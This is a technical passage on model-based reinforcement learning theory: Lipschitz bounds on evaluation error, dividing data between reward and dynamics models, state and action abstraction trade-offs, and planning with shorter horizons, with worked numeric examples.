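The simulation lemma has a different weakness in tasks with continuous states. Suppose a model predicts that a robot arm will stop at 30.1 degrees, and the arm actually stops at 30. The predicted and true distributions have no outcome in common, so ε_T is 2, just as if the model had predicted 200 degrees. The lemma's bound is then vacuous, even if a tenth of a degree makes no difference to the task.

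Lipschitz bounds use the distance between states instead. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if moving its input by some distance moves its output by at most L times that distance. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) showed that this constant is central to how prediction errors grow over many steps and affect estimated values. Its analysis assumes that the agent knows the true rewards. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to agents that learn both the rewards and the dynamics (how actions change the state) and then train entirely on simulated experience.

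Let ε_dyn be the largest distance between the predicted and the true next state. Let L_f, L_r and L_π be the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, the rewards and the policy. Suppose the real and simulated states are a distance d apart. The policy's actions then differ by at most L_π × d, so the next states differ by at most

L_f(1+L_π) × d + ε_dyn

Write K for L_f(1+L_π). After t steps the gap is at most ε_dyn(1 + K + … + K^(t−1)), and the rewards differ by at most L_r(1+L_π) times the gap, plus ε_R. If γK is below 1, the discounted sum of these differences is finite:

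evaluation error ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γL_r(1+L_π)ε_dyn/((1−γ)(1−γK))

The reward term has its usual form. The second term keeps one factor of 1/(1−γ), which accounts for errors adding up, but replaces the other with 1/(1−γK). The values below are for this second term, with γ = 0.99, ε_dyn = 0.001 and L_r(1+L_π) = 1.

| K | Limit on the error from the dynamics |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 9.9 |
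| 1.005 | 19.6 |
| 1.01 | 990 |

If K is below 1, earlier errors fade, and the extra factor stays bounded however long the horizon is. If K equals 1, errors persist without growing, and the bound has the same two factors as the simulation lemma. If K is above 1, errors grow at every step, and the bound soon becomes useless. The condition γL_f(1+L_π) < 1 becomes stricter over long horizons, since it requires K below 1.0101 at γ = 0.99 and below 1.0010 at γ = 0.999. Timor and colleagues leave open the case where this condition fails.

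The condition can fail even when errors shrink over time. Suppose the next state is the current state plus the action, and the policy moves the agent halfway to zero at each step. The gap between the real and simulated states then halves each time. But L_f is 1 and L_π is 0.5, so K is 1.5, because the formula assumes that the policy's reactions always push the two states further apart. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a similar bound for deterministic transitions, with a single constant for the policy and the model together. That constant can be smaller than K in such cases.

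Smoothness also limits how much a wrong next state can change the value. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (2024) shows that the optimal values of two states differ by at most their distance times L_r/(1−γL), where L is the Lipschitz constant of the transitions, whereas the simulation lemma allows a difference of V_MAX however close the states are. For tasks without discounting, the same paper bounds the change in the best average cost per step by the largest cost error plus a constant times the transition error, with no horizon factor.

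Designers have some control over these constants. The proof works with the Lipschitz constants of either the true task or the learned model, because the two can swap places, and the version that Luo and colleagues describe uses the smaller of the two transition constants. A designer can therefore tighten the bound by training a smoother model. But a model that is too smooth may predict the next state less accurately, which raises ε_dyn. Timor and colleagues warn that the bound improves only if the benefit of the smaller constant outweighs the increase in ε_dyn.

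They also connect smoothness to temporal straightening, a training method that encourages a model's internal states to move in nearly straight lines. They prove that if the step from one state to the next varies slowly across states, successive steps are almost parallel. But straight paths don't guarantee a small K. If the step is the same from every state, all paths are straight, but L_f is 1 and earlier errors never fade.

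### How far the Lipschitz bound is from measured errors

Timor and colleagues tested their bound on 525 configurations, each with a task, a fixed policy and a model with deliberate errors. In 150 synthetic configurations, the dynamics and rewards were smooth everywhere. The other 375 were linear-quadratic control tasks, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the reward is quadratic. A quadratic reward is Lipschitz only within a limited region, so they kept these runs inside one.

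| Tasks | Configurations | Median error as a share of the bound | Median overshoot | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 150 | 0.35% | 286 times | 99.95% |
| Linear-quadratic | 375 | 3.4% | 29 times | 99.9% |
| All | 525 | 1.5% | 65 times | 99.95% |

No configuration violated the bound, as the proof guarantees. The error was less than 1% of the bound in about two-thirds of the synthetic configurations, and more than half of the bound in nearly all the others. Because the bound is fairly tight for some tasks and very loose for others, no constant factor could correct it for both.

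All the dynamics were deterministic and the tasks were small, so the results may not hold for random outcomes or for states outside a limited region. The experiment also measured the error in evaluating a fixed policy, not the loss of a policy optimised in the wrong model. Optimisation might select a policy that reaches states where the model is too favourable, and evaluating a fixed policy involves no such selection.

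### Dividing a data budget

Because the bound separates the two kinds of error, Timor and colleagues use it to decide how much data to collect for each. Suppose the dynamics error falls as N^(−α) with N samples and the reward error as N^(−β). The bound is then smallest when

(dynamics samples)/(reward samples) = (α/β) × M × (c_rew/c_dyn) × (ε_dyn/ε_R)

where c_rew and c_dyn are the costs per sample and M is γL_r(1+L_π)/(1−γK). Longer horizons and less smooth models raise M, which favours dynamics data. The remaining errors on the right also depend on how the designer divides the budget, so the formula alone doesn't give the answer.

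They estimated α and β in a simulated task with a 12-dimensional state, using 2,000 to 200,000 samples and 100 training runs at each size. The exponents were 0.11 for the dynamics and 0.96 for the rewards, so ten times as much data reduced the reward error by about 89% but the dynamics error by only about 22%. These were average squared errors, while the bound uses the largest error. Part of the difference between the exponents may come from the task, since the reward model predicts one number and the dynamics model predicts twelve.

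With the general Lipschitz constants, the formula overestimated the best share of dynamics data in all 30 linear-quadratic configurations at γ = 0.8, by a median factor of about 2,000. When the constants were replaced with the measured effect of each error on the policy's value, the formula's predictions for 18 nonlinear configurations had a median error of about 5%. But measuring those effects requires evaluating the policy in altered versions of the task, which may be impractical for large tasks.

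### Random noise and systematic bias

Timor and colleagues also analyse how reward errors affect training with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that estimates from sample runs how to change a policy's parameters. Suppose each observed reward includes independent noise with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The noise doesn't bias the estimated direction of improvement. It only adds variance of at most

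σ²HW²/(n(1−γ)²)

where H is the number of steps per run, n is the number of runs and W measures how sensitive the policy's action probabilities are to its parameters. Doubling the number of runs halves this limit, so a designer can compensate for noisy rewards with more data.

Whether to buy a few accurate reward labels or many noisy ones depends on how quickly the noise variance falls as the price rises. For a fixed labelling budget, the limit on the added variance is proportional to the price of labelling one run times the noise variance at that price. The most accurate labels are therefore best if doubling the price cuts the variance by more than half, and the cheapest are best if it cuts the variance by less. Averaging the opinions of more independent annotators leaves the limit unchanged, because twice as many annotators cost twice as much and halve the variance. The calculation leaves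 out the cost of the runs themselves, and expensive runs would favour more accurate labels.

Systematic bias doesn't average out. If the rewards are too high or too low by an amount b(s, a) that depends on the state and action, the expected squared error of the estimated direction is

(variance of one run's estimate)/n + (size of the bias in the direction)²

More runs reduce only the first term. The second term is nonzero unless the bias adds the same total to every policy's return, as a constant shift does in episodes of fixed length.

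The errors of a learned reward model belong in this second category, even if they come from random noise in its training data. After training, the model gives the same wrong reward each time the agent returns to a state, so further simulated runs can't correct the error.

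## When does a coarser description give a better policy?

The earlier sections compared a coarse description with a fine one that the agent could have known exactly. An agent that learns from data has to estimate both. The more states it distinguishes, the fewer observations it has of each, so merging states reduces estimation error but adds approximation error.

Suppose a workshop receives one part a day, of a type drawn at random from 100, and works on it with tool A or tool B. Success gives a reward of 1 and failure gives 0. On 90 of the types, A succeeds with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and on the other ten these probabilities are reversed. The agent knows that its choice of tool doesn't affect which part arrives next, and it has the same number of trial results for each tool on each type. With the fine description, it picks the tool that did better on the current part's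 type. With the coarse description, it ignores types and picks the tool that did better overall. At γ = 0.9, the best policy has a value of 6, and the expected losses are as follows.

| Trials of each tool on each type | Chance that the fine description gives the wrong tool for a type | Loss with the fine description | Loss with the coarse description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.80 | 0.22 |
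| 5 | 27% | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 10% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 2% | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.004 | 0.20 |

The coarse description's loss of 0.20 is approximation error, which more data cannot remove. The agent uses tool A on the ten types that need B, and so loses 0.2 a day on a tenth of all days. The fine description has only estimation error, which comes from having too little data. It is the better choice from the 21st trial onwards.

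### A bound with two terms

The bound by Jiang and colleagues for merging similar states has a second part, which earlier sections left out by assuming unlimited data. In full, it is

value loss ≤ (2/(1−γ)²) × (approximation term + estimation term)

approximation term = ε_R + γε_T/(2(1−γ))

estimation term = (1/(1−γ)) × √(ln(2N|A|/δ)/(2n))

Here N is the number of abstract states, and n is the number of observations of the least-observed pair of abstract state and action. The bound holds with probability at least 1−δ.

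The estimation term comes from a single Bellman update. For each abstract state and action, the agent averages at least n observations of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Each observation lies between 0 and V_MAX, so the square root follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average is likely to be from its expected value. Requiring all N|A| averages to be accurate at once only increases the logarithm, so the number of abstract states affects the estimation term mainly through n. In the workshop, ignoring types gives the agent 100 times as many observations of each tool, which cuts the estimation term by a factor of more than ten.

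The bound has the right shape but is much too large. With δ = 0.05, the fine description's bound falls below the coarse one's only after about 12,000 trials of each tool on each type, instead of 21, and doesn't fall below V_MAX until about 180,000. A better learning algorithm could not eliminate estimation error. Chen and colleagues report that algorithms that estimate a model and plan in it already achieve the best possible dependence on the amount of data, even when data are very scarce.

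### Choosing between descriptions with a statistical test

The designer can't compare the two bounds because ε_R and ε_T are unknown. Measuring them would require a good model of the original states, and the designer is merging states because there is too little data to learn one. Jiang and colleagues instead compare the two descriptions directly. Their method requires the fine description to be a refinement of the coarse one, meaning that each fine group lies within a single coarse group.

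The test has three steps:

1. Estimate the coarse model from the data and compute its optimal action values.
2. Apply one Bellman update to these values, using the fine model estimated from the same data.
3. Choose the fine description if any value changes by at least twice the fine description's estimation term, calculated with δ/3 in place of δ. Otherwise choose the coarse one.

A small change might be noise, so it doesn't justify splitting the groups. In the workshop, the coarse model gives tool A a success rate of 0.58, while the fine model gives about 0.4 for the ten types that need B. This difference of 0.18 exceeds the threshold only after about 60,000 trials of each tool on each type. Between 21 and 60,000 trials, the test therefore picks the worse description, which loses up to 0.2. The threshold is this high largely because it assumes that each observation can vary by V_MAX, which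 is 10. Here only the reward varies, by at most 1. With a threshold a tenth as large, the test would switch to the fine model after about 400 trials.

Jiang and colleagues prove a guarantee for the chosen description. At γ = 0.9, its loss is at most 200 times the smaller of these two sums:

- the fine description's approximation term plus 21 times its estimation term
- 21 times the coarse description's approximation term plus 19 times its estimation term

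Without the factors of 21 and 19, these would be the separate bounds for the two descriptions. Using the test therefore increases the bound by at most a factor proportional to the effective horizon, compared with knowing in advance which bound is smaller. In the proof, if the test keeps the coarse description, that description's values nearly satisfy the fine model's Bellman equation, so the fine model's errors also limit the coarse policy's loss. If the test rejects the coarse description, its errors must have been large enough to cross the threshold.

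The guarantee doesn't require either description to be exact, unlike that of an earlier test by Hallak and colleagues (2013), which is guaranteed to find an exact description only as the amount of data grows without limit. But it does assume independent samples that cover every state and action, and data from an agent following an exploration policy are not strictly independent. For a longer chain of refinements, the designer can run the test repeatedly, starting with the coarsest description, but the guarantee then worsens by a polynomial in the effective horizon. The guarantee doesn't cover a choice between two unrelated sets of features, such as a machine's age and its temperature.

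A more familiar approach is to hold back some data and use it to evaluate the policy from each description. Jiang and colleagues explain why this is hard over long horizons. One method uses only recorded runs in which every action matches the policy under evaluation. If the recorded actions were random choices between two equally likely options, only one ten-step run in 1,024 would match on average. Another method builds a model from the held-back data and evaluates the policy there, but the designer must also choose a description of the states for that model.

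### Planning with a smaller discount factor

Errors in the transition model cause more value loss over longer horizons, so an agent with a poor model may do better if it plans with a smaller discount factor than the task's. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) analyse this choice in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. Let γ_eval be the task's discount factor and γ the smaller one used for planning.

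Switching from γ_eval to γ lowers the best policy's value by at most 1/(1−γ_eval) − 1/(1−γ), because no reward exceeds 1. The agent's own policy is worth at least as much under γ_eval as under γ, because no reward is negative. So the only other loss is the usual one from planning in a wrong model, now with the smaller discount factor. With exact rewards and the usual form of the simulation lemma, this gives

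value loss ≤ [1/(1−γ_eval) − 1/(1−γ)] + γε_T/(1−γ)²

The first term shrinks as γ rises and the second grows. For γ_eval = 0.99 and ε_T = 0.02, they are as follows.

| Planning horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Loss from the shorter horizon | Loss from the wrong model | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0 | 99 |
| 10 | 90 | 1.8 | 91.8 |
| 25 | 75 | 12 | 87 |
| 50 | 50 | 49 | 99 |
| 100 | 0 | 198 | 198 |

The bound is smallest at a horizon of about 1/(2ε_T), or 25 steps. If ε_T were below 0.005, the full horizon would be best. The improvement from 198 to 87 comes partly from the simulation lemma counting more misplaced probability than exists. If the second term is instead twice Lobel and Parr's bound, the total falls only from 99.5 to 82, and the best horizon is 42 steps.

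Jiang and colleagues go further and explain the benefit as a way to avoid overfitting, which is fitting the accidents of a small sample. They assume known rewards and n observations of each state and action, and replace the second term with

(2/(1−γ)²) × √(ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ)/(2n))

Π is the set of policies that could be optimal at the planning discount factor γ, for the given rewards and some set of transitions. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so Π contains one policy if a single action has the highest immediate reward in each state. The set can only grow as γ rises. When γ is close enough to 1, it contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) of the |A|^|S| possible policies, unless the highest immediate reward is the same in every state.

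The proof that the set never shrinks as γ rises works by slowing the task down. Suppose a policy is optimal for some transitions at γ = 0.9. Change those transitions so that the agent stays in its current state with probability 10/11 at each step and otherwise moves as before. At γ = 0.99, every policy's value is then ten times its old value, so the same policy is still optimal. A longer planning horizon therefore gives the agent more policies to choose from, and more chances to pick one that only looks good because of errors in its model.

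### How short the best horizon was in experiments

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks with ten states, two actions and γ_eval = 0.99. For each task, they drew 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 runs of ten steps, and planned with discount factors between 0 and 0.99. The best discount factor rose with the amount of data in almost all tasks, but the average best value stayed between about 0.4 and 0.65. A discount factor of 0.65 gives an effective horizon of about three steps, compared with a hundred for γ_eval.

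A related test measured each policy's value in both the estimated model and the true task. As the planning discount factor γ rose, the value in the estimated model kept rising, while the true value rose and then fell, which is the usual sign of overfitting. The bound can't explain the size of this effect, though. With 25 observations of each state-action pair, the average for the largest datasets, the bound is at least 99.7 out of 100 whatever γ is.

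Random tasks probably favour short horizons, because the effect of one action on later states fades quickly when each move is largely random. If the only reward were 50 steps away, an agent planning with γ = 0.65 would value it at less than a billionth of its size, and any error in its model could outweigh it. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify features of the rewards and transitions that limit the loss from a short horizon when the model is accurate.

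A shorter horizon can also help when the model is accurate but the agent can only sample from it. Jiang and colleagues tested UCT, a tree-search algorithm that plans by simulating possible futures, on a task whose episodes usually last hundreds of steps. They used 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated runs and varied the planning depth up to 20 steps. An intermediate depth worked best for each number of runs, and the best depth increased with the number of runs.

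One way to choose the discount factor γ is to split the data into three parts, plan with two of them, and evaluate the policy in a model built from the third. Over 10,000 random tasks, this performed nearly as well as the best fixed γ for each sample size, while no single fixed value was best at all of them. But the evaluation is biased when the third part is small. For example, a model built from a few observations has too little randomness, which can make a short-sighted policy look better than it is.

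A single planning horizon may also be wasteful if the model is good in some states and poor in others. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets the horizon separately for each state, using a learned estimate of how model errors accumulate around it. In its experiments, this method learned policies more efficiently than the model-based and model-free baselines.

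### Learning while acting on merged states

So far the data came first and the policy afterwards. An agent that learns as it acts also loses reward along the way. Its regret is the total reward it loses, compared with the optimal policy, over all its episodes. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States*, prove that for K episodes of H steps, an agent's regret is at most of order

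√(H⁵MK) + εHK

ignoring logarithmic factors. The agent stores one value for each of M groups of state-action pairs, and ε is the largest difference in Q* within a group. The first term is the cost of learning. It grows more slowly than K, so its average per episode shrinks to zero. The second is an additive cost of the merging, with a constant of 6 in the theorem, and the agent keeps paying it. With H = 100 and ε = 0.01, it comes to at most 6 per episode, out of a possible 100.

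Neither term depends on the number of original states or actions, so a coarse description can gain by using fewer groups. For example, in ten-step episodes, using 100 groups with ε = 0.01 instead of 10,000 groups with ε = 0 cuts the main learning term by a factor of ten and adds at most 0.6 per episode. With the theorem's constants and δ = 0.05, the coarse description has the smaller bound for about 50 trillion episodes. Its actual advantage probably ends much earlier, because the constants are worst-case.

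Dong and colleagues guarantee a per-step loss of order ε, and they point out that the guarantee for many other algorithms is of order εH. Van Roy removed the same horizon factor, H, in 2006 by weighting merged states by how often the agent visits them. Dong and colleagues' algorithm learns from its latest episode and gives recent updates more weight, so its averages follow its current behaviour. An agent that samples evenly from all its past episodes can lose εH per step. To encourage exploration, the algorithm starts every value at its maximum and adds a bonus to each update. The bonus depends on ε, so the designer has to know how inaccurate the state groups are.

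### Grouping actions

A recommendation system may have a thousand possible actions in each state. Li, Ju and Shroff (2023), in *Achieving Sample and Computational Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Action Space Reduction*, group similar actions and let the agent choose a group, from which a fixed rule then picks an action. They bound the value loss by an approximation error plus terms for limited data and limited computation:

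approximation error = 2β_R/(1−γ) + 2γβ_P/(1−γ)²

sampling error = 20γ × √(|S|G × ln(8|S|G/(δ(1−γ)))/(K(1−γ)³))

G is the number of groups and K is now the total number of samples. β_R is the largest difference in reward within a group. β_P is the share of probability that the actions in a group don't all have in common. For two actions, this is half the L1 distance between their probability distributions.

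In a simulation with five states and 1,000 actions, sorting the actions into 20 groups gave a better policy than no grouping when the agent had 10,000 samples in total. Grouping gave the agent 100 samples for each state and group, instead of two for each state and action. With ten million samples, the agent did better without groups.

Li and colleagues construct a task whose loss comes arbitrarily close to half their approximation error, and leave open whether the factor of two can be removed. It can be. When several states share an action, the abstract task can give the wrong value for both the best policy and the agent's own. When actions are grouped and a fixed rule picks among them, the grouped task describes exactly what happens when the agent chooses a group. The agent's policy therefore has the same value in the grouped and original tasks, and only the best policy's value can be wrong.

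β_P can also greatly overstate the differences in a large group. Suppose there are 50 actions and 50 next states, and each action rules out a different state and leads to the other 49 with equal probability. Any two actions are nearly identical, with an L1 distance of 0.04. But no next state is possible under all 50 actions, so β_P is 1, its maximum. At γ = 0.9, the transition part of the approximation error is then 180, on a scale where V_MAX is 10. If we measure each action's distance from the group average instead and drop the factor of two, it is 1.8.

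### The cost per episode, and who chooses the groups

Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, give the additive cost for groups of states with similar rewards and transitions. In episodes of H steps, merging costs at most a constant times

Hη_R + ½H²η_P

per episode, where η_R is the largest difference in reward between merged states and η_P the largest L1 distance between their probabilities of reaching each group. With H = 100, η_R = 0.01 and η_P = 0.001, the expression equals 1 + 5 = 6.

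They state that this loss is tight up to a constant factor, and that in the worst case no agent that observes only the groups can avoid it. These claims can hold only for small errors, because at H = 100 and η_P = 0.05 the transition part of the loss alone is 250, while the total reward in an episode is at most 100. Their agents run standard exploration algorithms on the groups as if they were ordinary states, and don't need the size of the error as an input. The loss can be lower or higher than in Dong and colleagues' theorem, where states with equal Q* but different rewards add no loss, but small differences in transitions can add an extra factor of H.

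Kandemir and Çelikok also study agents that choose their own groups while learning. An agent that scores a grouping by how well it predicts its own group labels can settle on one that is far too coarse. For instance, if every state is in the same group, the next group is trivial to predict. More data then never leads the agent to split states that need different actions, and it can keep losing reward at the same rate forever. An agent that instead checks whether its estimated values satisfy the Bellman equation avoids this problem, provided one of the candidate groupings is exact. The test for choosing between two descriptions uses the same kind of check.

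The saving in data also depends on having few candidate groupings. If the agent is given a grouping into X groups, the lower bound on its regret from learning grows as √X. The bound grows as √|S|, the same as with no grouping, if the agent has to consider every possible grouping of |S| states. For 10,000 states that form 100 groups, knowing the groups in advance lowers the bound by a factor of ten. An agent that has to find them among all possible groupings gets no such reduction in the worst case.
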